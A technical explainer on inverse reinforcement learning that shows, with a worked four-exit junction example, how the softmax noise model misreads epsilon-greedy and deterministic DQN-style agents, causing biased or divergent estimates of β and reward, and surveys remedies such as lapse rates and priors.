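# Inferring the goals of epsilon-greedy and deterministic agents: why the softmax noise model fits them badly, and what to use instead

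## How goals are inferred from behaviour, and how DQN-style agents choose actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a numerical score for what happens, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL instead tries to recover the reward from observed behaviour. Biologists have used IRL to understand animals, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and engineers have used it in robotics, autonomous driving and Google Maps.

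Most agents make mistakes, so an observer inferring their goals must assume something about how those mistakes arise. The usual assumption is the softmax model, under which an action becomes exponentially rarer the worse it is. DQN-style agents (named after the deep Q-network, a method that DeepMind introduced in 2013 to play Atari games) instead take the action they value most, except on a fixed share of steps, when they pick an action at random. An observer who assumes the wrong kind of mistake may infer the wrong goal.

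### Rewards, Q-values and action gaps

A robot stands at a junction with four exits. The north exit leads to a coin worth 1. The east exit leads to a corridor that gives no reward itself, but at its end the robot can either take another coin worth 1 or leave with nothing. The south exit leads out, with no reward. The west exit leads to a pit, with a reward of −10. The episode ends when the robot picks up a coin, leaves or falls into the pit.

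This is a small Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. Here γ is 0.9. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s.

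The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted reward from taking it and then following some policy. Q* is the version in which the agent acts optimally afterwards, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max_b Q*(s′, b) ]

where s′ is the next state and b ranges over the actions there. East therefore has a Q* of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because an optimal robot takes the coin at the end of the corridor. (For a robot that took that coin only half the time, the Q-value of going east would be 0.45.) The action gap is the difference in Q* between the best action in a state and another action, in other words the price of choosing that other action once and making no further mistakes.

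| Exit | What follows | Q* | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | A coin worth 1 | 1 | 0 |
| East | A corridor, then a coin worth 1 or nothing | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| South | The way out | 0 | 1 |
| West | The pit | −10 | 11 |

### Three models of how an agent acts on its reward

An observer who sees the robot go north can infer nothing about its reward without assuming some link between rewards and actions, called the behavioural model. If the agent follows some other rule, the model is misspecified, and Skalse and Abate expect this in practically every application to people. They also point out that the harm depends on what the inferred reward is for. An engineer who wants a machine to copy a skill can accept a wrong reward as long as the copy performs well, but someone who wants to know an agent's goals cannot.

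Most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models. The oldest is optimality: the agent only ever takes actions with the highest Q-value.

π(a|s) > 0 only if Q*(s, a) = max_b Q*(s, b)

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumes that the observed policy is optimal. But a large set of reward functions makes any given policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits every behaviour, since no action is then better than any other. Ng and Russell therefore preferred the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. The optimality assumption also doesn't allow for mistakes, so one suboptimal step rules out the true reward.

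The softmax model, which many papers call Boltzmann rationality, gives every action some probability:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b))

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the softmax model to inverse reinforcement learning. The parameter β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the agent chooses uniformly, and as β grows the policy approaches an optimal one. Adding a constant to all the Q-values in a state doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the action gaps, with each action's probability proportional to exp(−β × gap). With β = 1 the robot goes north 44% of the time, east 40% and south 16%, and walks into the pit about 7 times in a million. With β = 10 it goes north 73% of the time and east 27%, and almost never goes south or into the pit.

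Maximum causal entropy is the third model. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) set out the principle in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. The agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, E[ Σₜ γᵗ (R + αH(π(sₜ))) ], where H is the entropy of its choice in each state (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) and α sets the size of the bonus. The policy that results is again a softmax, with 1/α in the place of β, but over "soft" Q-values:

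Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γα log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s′, b)/α) ]

The two formulas differ in what the agent assumes about its own future choices. Q* takes the maximum over later actions, so under the softmax model the agent errs now but values each option as if it would never err again. The soft version replaces that maximum with a smoothed one, which is higher when several decent options lie ahead. At the junction, this changes which action the robot is most likely to take. With α = 1, the corridor, where the robot still has a choice to make, has a soft Q-value of 0.9 × log(e + 1), or about 1.18, against 1 for the northern coin, so the maximum-causal-entropy robot goes east 47% of the time and north 39%. As α approaches 0, both models converge to optimal behaviour.

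Skalse and Abate defend the entropy bonus with the example of a rail traveller who knows they make mistakes, and so may prefer a slower direct train to a faster route with a connection they could miss.

### Where the softmax comes from

Ramachandran and Amir wanted better actions to be more likely, and they chose an exponential distribution because it "satisfies our assumptions and is easy to reason with". Two other derivations are more principled.

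Economists derive the softmax from random shocks to utility. Each action's total utility is its value plus a random shock that the agent knows but the observer cannot see, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow a type I extreme value distribution, with cumulative distribution function exp(−exp(−x)), the action probabilities are exactly a softmax of the values. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) analysed the case where the agent also anticipates its future shocks. The values are then soft Q-values, and the economists' method is equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL when rewards are linear in features of the situation. If the agent instead plans as though there will be no shocks after the current one, its action probabilities are a softmax over Q*.

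The other derivation finds the least committal distribution that fits what the observer knows, meaning the one with the highest entropy. Suppose the observer knows only the average Q-value that the agent achieves in a state. The highest-entropy distribution over actions with that average satisfies −log π(a) − 1 + βQ(a) + μ = 0, where β and μ are the multipliers that enforce the average and make the probabilities sum to one. Therefore π(a) is proportional to exp(βQ(a)). *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) extends the argument to sequences of decisions. The policy must then match the demonstrator's average features, such as time spent on each kind of terrain, and the multipliers are the weights of the reward function. This method counts only the entropy of the agent's choices, because the entropy of whole trajectories also includes the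 environment's randomness and would bias the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

The first derivation assumes that noise changes the agent's choice only when it outweighs the difference in value between actions, so a large difference is hard to overcome. The second assumes that the observer knows an average and nothing else about how the errors arise.

### From observed steps to a posterior over rewards

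Since many rewards fit the same behaviour, Ramachandran and Amir proposed keeping a probability for each of them. The observer starts with a prior P(R) and updates it on the data D, a list of observed states and actions, by Bayes' theorem:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D)

The likelihood P(D | R) is where the behavioural model enters. For the softmax model it is a product over the observed steps:

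P(D | R) = ∏ₜ [ exp(βQ*(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(sₜ, b)) ]

with Q* computed for the candidate reward R. Strictly, the probability of the data also contains the chance of each transition in the environment, but those factors are the same for every candidate reward and cancel, as Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) show in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The product form assumes a policy that stays fixed during the observation, which suits a trained agent better than one still learning.

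Suppose an observer at the junction is considering two possible rewards, the true one and one under which the corridor's coin is worth 2, making the Q* of going east 1.8. Each starts at 50%, and β is 1. The robot goes north on all three of its visits. How much each step counts as evidence depends only on the behavioural model, which gives a step north probability 0.44 under the true reward and 0.28 under the other. Three steps north therefore favour the true reward by about 4 to 1, raising its posterior to 80%. If the robot had gone east on the third visit, the posterior would be 62%.

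In realistic problems the expensive part is finding Q* afresh for every candidate reward. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues avoid it by proposing Q-values first and computing the reward from them, which takes a single pass through the Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γE[ max_b Q*(s′, b) ]

The softmax is still the default nineteen years after Ramachandran and Amir. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), which scales the Bayesian approach to two Atari games seen as raw pixels, calls it "the standard Boltzmann rationality model" and adopts it without further argument. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses it. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) names the same model but computes its Q-values by soft value iteration,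 the procedure that belongs to maximum causal entropy, so the two models are not always clearly separated in practice.

### How a DQN agent learns and acts

Q-learning estimates Q* by trial and error. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. It then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target, r + γ max_b Q(s′, b), which combines the reward with its current estimates for the next state. At the junction, the estimate for going east starts to rise once the robot has found the coin at the end of the corridor.

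Because the target contains a maximum, it does not depend on what the robot does next. If the robot wanders into the corridor and then leaves without the coin on a random step, the target for going east still uses the value of taking the coin. Q-learning thus estimates the value of acting greedily even while the agent explores.

A table of Q-values works for a junction. It is hopeless for a video game, where nearly every screen is new. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network. Their agent repeats this loop:

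1. The network takes in the last four frames of the game and puts out one estimated Q-value for each available action.
2. With probability ε the agent draws an action at random. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate.
3. It stores what happened (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay memory, which holds the most recent million frames.
4. It draws 32 stored transitions at random and computes the Q-learning target for each.
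5. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between estimates and targets.

Random draws from memory break up the strong correlation between neighbouring frames, which would otherwise make the training unstable.

Step 2 is the epsilon-greedy policy, and ε is the exploration rate, which Mnih and colleagues lowered as training went on. The random draw covers all n actions, including the greedy one, so the probabilities are:

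π(a|s) = 1 − ε + ε/n for the action with the highest Q-value

π(a|s) = ε/n for every other action

With ε = 0.1, a robot that has learned the right Q-values leaves the four-exit junction by the north exit with probability 0.925 and by each of the other exits with probability 0.025. These probabilities are the same whether a wrong exit reduces its expected return by 0.1 or by 11. Mnih and colleagues used games with between 4 and 18 valid actions. With 18 actions and the same ε, each non-greedy action would have probability of about 0.0056.

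Setting ε to 0 gives the argmax policy, which always takes the highest-valued action. If the learned values are 1.05 for east and 1 for north, the agent goes east every time. An argmax agent satisfies the optimality model exactly if its learned values rank the best action first in every state.

Ramachandran and Amir excluded exploring agents from their model. The observed agent could have learned its policy by reinforcement learning, but they assumed it was trying to maximise its reward. They gave an agent that explores with an epsilon-greedy policy as an example of what this assumption rules out.

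### Why infer a goal that somebody wrote down

Inferring a DQN agent's goal can be useful even though its designers know its reward function. Training shapes behaviour only in the situations that the agent meets, and the goal it ends up with may differ from the reward it was trained on. For example, if the northern coin always lay behind a green door during training, a network that gives high values to coins would act identically to one that gives high values to green doors, and both would earn the same reward. If the coin were then moved behind a red door, the two networks would act differently.

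For an agent that acts on Q-values, "the goal it learned" has an exact meaning. Each optimal Q-function in a discounted MDP corresponds to exactly one expected reward function, so anyone with the network and a model of the environment can use the equation for R above to compute the reward for which the learned values would be optimal. That reward may be messy, because every estimation error in the network appears in it as spurious reward. An observer who sees only the actions has to infer the reward by IRL.

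The training reward may also differ from what people think of as the task. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive change in the game score with 1 and every negative change with −1 so that the same settings would work across games. They acknowledged that their agent could not distinguish large rewards from small ones. An observer who assumed it was maximising the score would therefore be slightly wrong.

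IRL has a limit that no choice of noise model removes. Skalse and Abate prove that, under all three standard models, the remaining ambiguity about the reward is harmless if the inferred reward is used only in the environment it came from, but that the reward is not guaranteed to carry over to a new one. For example, someone who sees the robot only where the coin is behind the green door cannot tell whether its goal is the coin or the door without also watching it somewhere else.

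Researchers can also use agents with known rewards to test inference methods. Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and trained Q-learning agents on them, tuning the learning rate so that the agents came close to the optimal policy without reaching it. They knew the true rewards, so they could measure the error in each inferred reward. Their softmax-based method had substantially lower error than Ng and Russell's.

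## Random exploration read through a softmax likelihood

Ramachandran and Amir excluded exploring agents from their model, but an observer can still feed an exploring agent's steps into a softmax likelihood and get an answer. The robot at the junction (the four-action example) shows what is wrong with that answer. Its four exits have Q-values of 1, 0.9, 0 and −10, it has learned those values correctly, and its exploration rate is 0.1. Nobody disputes the arithmetic that follows, but people disagree about how much it matters in practice and what an observer should do about it.

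### How the odds of a mistake depend on its cost

Take the probability of some wrong action a and divide it by the probability of the best action, a*. Under the softmax model the normalising sum cancels, which leaves

log [ π(a|s) / π(a*|s) ] = −β × (action gap of a)

For an epsilon-greedy agent with n actions the same quantity is

log [ π(a|s) / π(a*|s) ] = log [ (ε/n) / (1 − ε + ε/n) ]

The first expression decreases linearly with the gap, with slope −β, while the second doesn't depend on the gap. In the four-action example, the second equals log(0.025/0.925), or −3.61, for the corridor, the way out and the pit.

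To give each wrong exit its true odds, a softmax would need a β of 36 for the corridor, where the gap is 0.1, 3.6 for the way out, and 0.33 for the pit. It has only one β for all three, so it must get at least two of them wrong.

*Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions* (Reverdy and Leonard, 2015) plots the softmax probability of picking the first of two options against its advantage over the second. The curve is S-shaped and passes through 50% where the options are equal, and β sets its slope at that point. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 would produce a step instead, picking the first option 5% of the time when it is worse and 95% of the time when it is better, however small or large the difference.

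People who design learning agents know this difference well because they choose between the two rules for exploration. artint.info's *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of an AI textbook, describes it as a weakness of epsilon-greedy exploration that random actions are chosen without regard to how bad they are, and suggests the softmax for agents that should concentrate on promising actions. An observer who assumes a softmax when the agent is epsilon-greedy will treat random steps as evidence about values, though they contain none.

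### The β that fits best

Suppose first that the observer knows the reward and wants only to estimate β. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the β that makes the observed actions most probable. For N observed choices in one state, the log-likelihood in Reverdy and Leonard's form is

ℓ(β) = Σₜ [ βQ(aₜ) − log Σ_b exp(βQ(b)) ]

Its derivative with respect to β is

dℓ/dβ = Σₜ [ Q(aₜ) − Σ_b π_β(b) Q(b) ]

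where π_β is the softmax policy with that β. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best fit:

average Q-value of the observed actions = average Q-value under the fitted softmax

The second derivative is −N times the variance of the Q-values under the model. This is negative unless all the actions are equally good, so the log-likelihood has at most one peak. Economists use the same matching condition in choice models, where the quantity to match might be the price or travel time of the option a person picks. In *Maximum likelihood estimation*, Bierlaire derives the condition for any number of such attributes and credits Daniel McFadden's 1974 work with showing that there are no local peaks below the highest one.

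So the fit depends on the data only through an average of Q-values. How often the agent took its best action doesn't enter separately, and an average is sensitive to extreme values. In the four-action example the robot's average is

0.925 × 1 + 0.025 × 0.9 + 0.025 × 0 + 0.025 × (−10) = 0.6975

The robot enters the pit on one step in 40, which lowers the average by 0.25. The softmax matches the resulting average of 0.6975 when β is about 0.47. Even at that β, it gives the pit a probability of only 0.002, so it matches the average by predicting that the robot leaves by the south exit about ten times as often as it really does.

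| Exit | Q* | True probability | Fitted softmax (β = 0.47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (coin) | 1 | 0.925 | 0.39 |
| East (corridor) | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.37 |
| South (way out) | 0 | 0.025 | 0.24 |
| West (pit) | −10 | 0.025 | 0.002 |

This is the best fit that any softmax over the true Q-values can achieve. The robot chooses north 37 times as often as east, but under the fitted model the two choices are almost equally likely.

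The usual measure of such a misfit is the average loss per step, in nats. The loss on a step is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the agent's action, so one extra nat means a probability smaller by a factor of e, about 2.7. The fitted softmax has an average loss of about 1.09 nats, compared with 0.35 for the true epsilon-greedy probabilities and 1.39 for a model that gives every exit a probability of one quarter. Most of the softmax's loss, 0.88 of the 1.09, comes from the ordinary steps north, because it gives them too low a probability each time.

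### How one bad exit sets the fit

If the pit is worth −1 instead of −10, the robot's behaviour doesn't change, because north is still the best exit and the random steps are still random. But the robot's average Q-value rises to 0.9225, and the fitted β rises to about 2.84. A deeper pit, worth −100, lowers both.

| Value of the pit | Average Q-value | Fitted β | Fitted probability of north | Loss per step (nats) |
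|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.92 | 2.84 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| −10 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 1.09 |
| −100 | −1.55 | 0.027 | 0.33 | 1.18 |

In the last row, the softmax probability of the pit is roughly right, at 2.2%, but the choice among the other three exits is modeled as more or less random. Three robots that act identically thus get values of β that differ by a factor of about 100.

The fitted β is erratic in small samples. Suppose the observer watches 40 steps that match the true proportions exactly, with 37 to the north and one through each of the other exits. With the pit at −10, the fitted β is 0.47. If the robot had gone north on the step that took it into the pit, the fitted β would be 9.7. About 36% of all 40-step records contain no step into the pit, so luck largely determines whether the robot looks nearly random or nearly perfect.

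With more data, the estimate of β depends less on chance, but the error from fitting the wrong noise model remains. Reverdy and Leonard simulated choices among ten options by a softmax agent whose true β was 4. With fewer than 50 choices their estimates tended to be too high, and with more than 100 they settled around the true value in the way the theory predicts. But the theory assumes that the choices come from a softmax. For the epsilon-greedy robot, the estimate settles at 0.47. This is the β of the softmax policy closest to the robot's own, meaning the one with the smallest extra loss per step (0.74 nats here), and it doesn't correspond to anything in how the robot chooses.

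An observer normally fits one β to everything the agent does, so the average runs over all the states, and the pit distorts the fit even in states without one. In the corridor beyond the east exit, for example, the robot takes the coin 95% of the time. If the observer fitted the corridor alone, β would be 2.94 and the softmax would match the robot's behaviour there exactly, because with two actions there is only one gap to fit. If the observer sees the robot equally often at the junction and in the corridor and fits both at once, β is 1.41, and the model predicts that the robot takes the coin only 80% of the time.

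This complicates a sensible proposal for choosing β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that earlier work often set β to 1 or to another fixed value chosen by rule of thumb. They recommend first fitting β to a person's behavior as they pursue a known reward, then using that β to infer unknown rewards. This works only if β carries over from one reward to another. They checked this for simulated people with planning biases, and found that the fitted β hardly varied between rewards for short-sighted planners but varied more for overoptimistic ones. They didn't test epsilon-greedy agents. On the figures above, an observer who calibrated β at the junction with the shallow pit would be using six times the value that fits the junction with the deep pit.

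### What a random step says about the reward

The problem is different when the reward is unknown. Let β be 2.84, and suppose the observer considers two hypotheses about the pit. Under the severe hypothesis it is worth −10, and under the mild one it is worth −1. Both give the other exits their true values. The severe hypothesis is true.

The observer compares them using a Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. The natural logarithm of the Bayes factor is a sum over the observed steps, so evidence accumulates step by step and is also measured in nats.

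A softmax robot with β = 2.84 would step into the mild pit about once in 530 visits and into the severe one about 1.5 times in 100 trillion. When the real robot steps in, the step is improbable under both hypotheses, but the Bayes factor from that single step is about 126 billion to 1 in favour of the mild pit. An observer who started at a million to one in favour of the severe pit would now favour the mild pit by more than 100,000 to one.

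All the robot's other steps count very slightly the other way, because avoiding the pit is a little more to be expected if the pit is severe. Each of them is worth about 0.002 nats. It would take some 13,600 steps without a fall to cancel one fall, and the robot falls in about once every 40. On average, therefore, the data favour the false hypothesis by

2.84 × 0.025 × 9 − 0.002 ≈ 0.64 nats per step

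where 0.025 is the chance of a random step into the pit and 9 is the difference between the two hypotheses about its value. The evidence never turns round. The longer the observer watches, the more certain the wrong conclusion becomes. With this β, the true reward even predicts the robot worse than blind guessing would, at 1.45 nats per step against 1.39.

Ghosal and colleagues prove the general version of this. If someone makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true reward is at most exp(−β × gap), where the gap is how much worse that choice was than the best one. This bound shrinks exponentially as the assumed β increases. That is appropriate for a softmax agent, whose large mistakes really are that rare. But an epsilon-greedy agent makes large mistakes as often as small ones, and each mistake counts against the true reward in proportion to its size.

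An epsilon-greedy likelihood gives a step north a probability of 0.925 and a step into the pit 0.025 under both hypotheses, because north is the best exit under both. The Bayes factor is therefore exactly 1 after any number of steps, and the observer's opinion about the pit does not change. This is the right result, because the robot's behaviour at the junction carries no information about how bad the pit is, except that it is worse than the northern coin. To learn more, the observer would have to watch the robot where its preferred action depends on how bad the pit is, for instance where it can take a short slippery path along the edge of the pit or a long safe one around it.

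Could the observer avoid the error by not committing to a β? Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, put a prior on β as well as on the reward and inferred the two together, having called Ramachandran and Amir's original choice of likelihood "ad hoc". In the four-action example this helps, but not enough. Each hypothesis can now have the β that suits it best, which is 2.84 for the mild pit and 0.47 for the severe one. The losses are then 0.82 and 1.09 nats per step, so the mild pit still wins by 0.28. After 40 typical steps that comes to odds of about 60,000 to 1. (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested their method on demonstrators that followed a softmax themselves, for which the problem doesn't arise.)

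A good fit also doesn't show that the inferred reward is right. Skalse and Abate prove that softmax policies can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability, provided the observer is free to choose the reward. The epsilon-greedy robot's policy meets this condition, so an unrestricted softmax observer could match it perfectly, with a loss of 0.35 nats, by inferring that the corridor, the way out and the pit are equally bad. With β = 2.84, each would have a value of −0.27.

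Several researchers have responded by adding random steps to the softmax itself. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues, working on learning from human comparisons, assumed that people follow the softmax 90% of the time and otherwise answer at random, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) includes uniform noise so that one stray action in a log can't reduce the likelihood to zero. Psychologists also account for random responses. In a perception test, a child who stops paying attention will guess, and will get even the easiest items wrong some of the time. If the child guesses on 5% of trials with two possible answers, accuracy levels off at 97.5%. According to *Psychophysical measurements in children*, some researchers estimate this lapse rate along with the curve's other parameters, because ignoring it can badly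 distort the rest of the fitted curve.

### A clumsier robot or a milder pit

An observer who uses the softmax model misreads random exploration in two ways. The observer mainly underestimates the agent's competence when β is low, and mainly underestimates how bad the bad outcomes are when β is high. The table shows the second effect in the four-action example. Its middle column gives the average evidence for the mild pit over the severe one, and its last column gives the pit value that would best fit the robot's behaviour if the observer knew the values of the other three exits.

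| Assumed β | Evidence for the mild pit (nats per step) | Best-fitting value of the pit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | −0.03 | −4.8 |
| 1 | 0.17 | −1.8 |
| 2.84 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 0.66 |

The true value is −10 in every row. At β = 10, the observer estimates that the pit is a better way out than the south exit. At β = 0.47, the observer slightly prefers the severe hypothesis to the mild one, but still estimates that the pit is about half as bad as it is, and this β implies that the robot goes north only 39% of the time. The estimates in the last column don't depend on the pit's true value. A pit worth −1,000 would give the same estimates, because the robot would fall into it just as often.

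Experiments on how to set β support the same conclusion, although most of them used softmax demonstrators. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it, and they advise erring on the low side. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues tested every combination of four true and four assumed values of β in small gridworlds. They similarly found that, with few demonstrations, their method did best when it assumed a β somewhat below the true one.

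The closest thing to a direct test is in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017). The demonstrator took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one the other 20%, in 200 random gridworlds, each with 81 cells and eight kinds of terrain whose rewards the observer had to infer. Brown and Niekum used a softmax likelihood to compute an upper bound, meant to hold with 95% confidence, on how much worse than optimal a policy based on the inferred reward might be. When they set β to 50, the true shortfall often exceeded the bound, and they concluded that the inference was overfitting the noise by treating the demonstrations as optimal. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave bounds that were reliable and still usefully tight. Earlier papers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrators. The experiment measured policy performance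 rather than the inferred rewards, so it confirms that random steps do harm at high β but doesn't show that they do so by making bad terrain seem less bad than it is.

Other kinds of mistake can also make bad outcomes look mild. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe an agent in a gridworld that heads for a poor reward nearby because it doesn't look far enough ahead to see a better one. An observer who assumes the agent follows a softmax with β = 10 can explain that route only by supposing that the poor reward is not much worse than the good one. In their experiments on random MDPs and a simulated car, inference was far worse when the observer wrongly assumed a softmax than when it modelled the agent's actual flaw correctly.

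While the robot stays at its junction, someone who thinks the pit is worth −0.08 will still predict correctly that it usually goes north. The misjudged penalty becomes a problem when a planner uses the inferred reward somewhere else and has to decide how much risk of a fall to accept. Brown and Niekum give a small example of such a decision, using a single clean demonstration instead of a noisy one. The demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones but not by how much. The most likely reward made them only marginally worse, and the policy based on it avoided red cells less carefully than a policy that allowed for the possibility that they were very bad.

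## Deterministic policies, zero probabilities and likelihoods that diverge

If the exploration rate is 0, the robot at the junction follows an argmax policy and goes north on every visit. The softmax likelihood then keeps rising as β increases, so no finite β maximizes it and the estimate diverges. The strict optimality model fits this robot perfectly, but a single exploratory step away from north would make the likelihood zero.

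### Why faultless behaviour sends β to infinity

Suppose again that the observer knows the reward and wants only to estimate β. For N steps north the log-likelihood is

ℓ(β) = −N log(1 + e^(−0.1β) + e^(−β) + e^(−11β))

As β grows, the exponentials shrink and ℓ rises towards 0, but at any finite β the exponentials are still positive, so ℓ stays below 0.

| β | Probability of north | Log-likelihood of ten steps north |
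|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | −8.2 |
| 10 | 0.73 | −3.1 |
| 50 | 0.993 | −0.067 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | −0.00045 |

The matching condition for the best β explains why. The softmax's average Q-value would have to equal the robot's, which is 1, the highest possible. With any finite β it is lower, because the softmax gives the worse exits some probability. *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018) describes the general case, in which the observed total lies on the edge of its possible range and no finite estimate maximises the likelihood. Over ten steps at the junction, the total Q-value can lie anywhere from −100 to 10, and the robot's total is 10.

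Statisticians know this problem from logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. A softmax over two actions is a logistic regression with the difference in Q-values as its predictor and β as its coefficient. *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models* (Albert and Anderson, 1984) proved that the estimate has an infinite component exactly when the data are separated. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (Ghosh, Li and Mitra, 2015) gives the example of a study in which every infected person is older than 25 and every uninfected person is younger. Age minus 25 separates the two groups perfectly, so a larger coefficient on it always improves the fit. This is called complete separation, and an argmax agent produces it by always taking the action with the higher Q-value. If the sample also contains two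 people aged exactly 25, one infected and one not, the separation is only quasi-complete. The same happens if the robot also visits a junction with two equally good exits and sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. β still diverges, but the log-likelihood rises towards N log ½ instead of 0.

Software can hide the divergence. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) warns that fitting programs typically report finite estimates and standard errors that are "mere artefacts". At the junction, a program that stopped once the log-likelihood of ten steps was within 0.0001 of zero would report a β of about 115, or about 207 with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸.

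An exploring robot can cause the same problem by chance. With ε = 0.1, about 46% of ten-step records and 4% of 40-step records contain only steps north. Observing the robot for longer makes such records rarer, but it doesn't help with an argmax robot, which steps north on every visit.

### Which reward the estimate heads towards

Fixing β at 1 doesn't prevent divergence when the reward is unknown. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every Q* by 10, which has the same effect on the softmax as multiplying β by 10. So if some reward makes all the observed actions strictly best, larger multiples of it always fit better, and the reward diverges instead of β. The maximum-causal-entropy method has the same problem. In the algorithm Gleave and Toyer describe, each round raises the weight on any feature that the demonstrator collects more often than the model predicts. The robot collects the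 northern coin every time, and the model always predicts a slightly lower frequency, so the coin's weight never stops rising.

The ratios between the rewards may still converge, and they contain most of what an observer wants to know. *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* (Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, 2003) derives their limit when the observer penalises large parameters and shrinks the penalty to zero. Once the parameters are large, the smallest gap between a chosen option and a rejected one dominates the loss, because the terms for larger gaps are exponentially smaller. The limit is therefore the direction that maximises the smallest gap for parameters of a given size. The proof covers logistic regression with any number of classes.

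At the junction, this limit is easy to compute if the observer treats the Q-values of the four exits as free parameters. With a penalty on squared values, the direction of the estimate approaches 0.75 for north and −0.25 for each of the other exits. With a penalty on absolute values, it approaches 1 for north and 0 for the others. Both directions give the corridor and the pit the same value, although the true values of the four exits are 1, 0.9, 0 and −10.

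An observer who uses no penalty gets one of these answers anyway. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analysed plain gradient descent on the logistic loss. After t steps the parameters are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution for squared values and ρ(t) is a remainder that grows much more slowly than log t. The scale diverges while the direction converges, but both do so slowly. Going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles the size of the parameters, and the error in their direction shrinks only like 1/log t for almost every data set, even though the loss falls like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues add that coordinate descent, which adjusts one parameter at a time, leads instead to the solution for absolute values, and that the popular optimiser Adam changes the bias again. Two observers with the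 same data and the same likelihood can thus infer different rewards because they used different optimisers.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts this with linear regression, where many finite solutions can fit the data perfectly and gradient descent converges to the one with the smallest norm. Separable data have no finite solution, so only the limiting direction is meaningful. These theorems assume scores linear in the unknown parameters, but Q* isn't linear in the rewards because it contains a maximum over later actions. Rosset and colleagues' argument about the smallest gap still works because Q* scales with the rewards, but the result for gradient descent doesn't automatically carry over.

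### What a prior on β decides

A Bayesian observer can keep the estimate of β finite by giving β a prior. For example, under an exponential prior, which makes larger values less likely, the most probable β is finite even after the robot has gone north on every visit.

| Prior mean of β | After 10 steps north | After 1,000 steps north |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 69 |
| 100 | 46 | 92 |

The estimates are finite, but they reflect the prior and the length of the record more than the robot. After ten steps, the wider prior gives twice the β of the narrower one. β also keeps rising with the logarithm of the number of steps, although the robot's behavior never changes. With a uniform prior between 0 and 100, the most probable value would be 100.

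The shape of the prior also matters. A common default for logistic regression is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a coefficient with this prior has no posterior mean if its own predictor separates the data, as happens here. The likelihood approaches 1 as β grows, so the posterior's tail is as heavy as the prior's. In their simulations, Cauchy priors produced extremely large coefficients even when the posterior mean existed. They recommend priors with lighter tails, such as the normal.

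Some statisticians avoid choosing a width by penalising the likelihood with the Jeffreys prior, which they derive from the model itself. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) reports that David Firth proposed this penalty in 1993 to reduce bias, and that later simulations found finite estimates even under separation. For the robot, the penalty gives a β of about 30 after ten steps and 76 after a thousand, so the estimate still depends on how long the observer watched.

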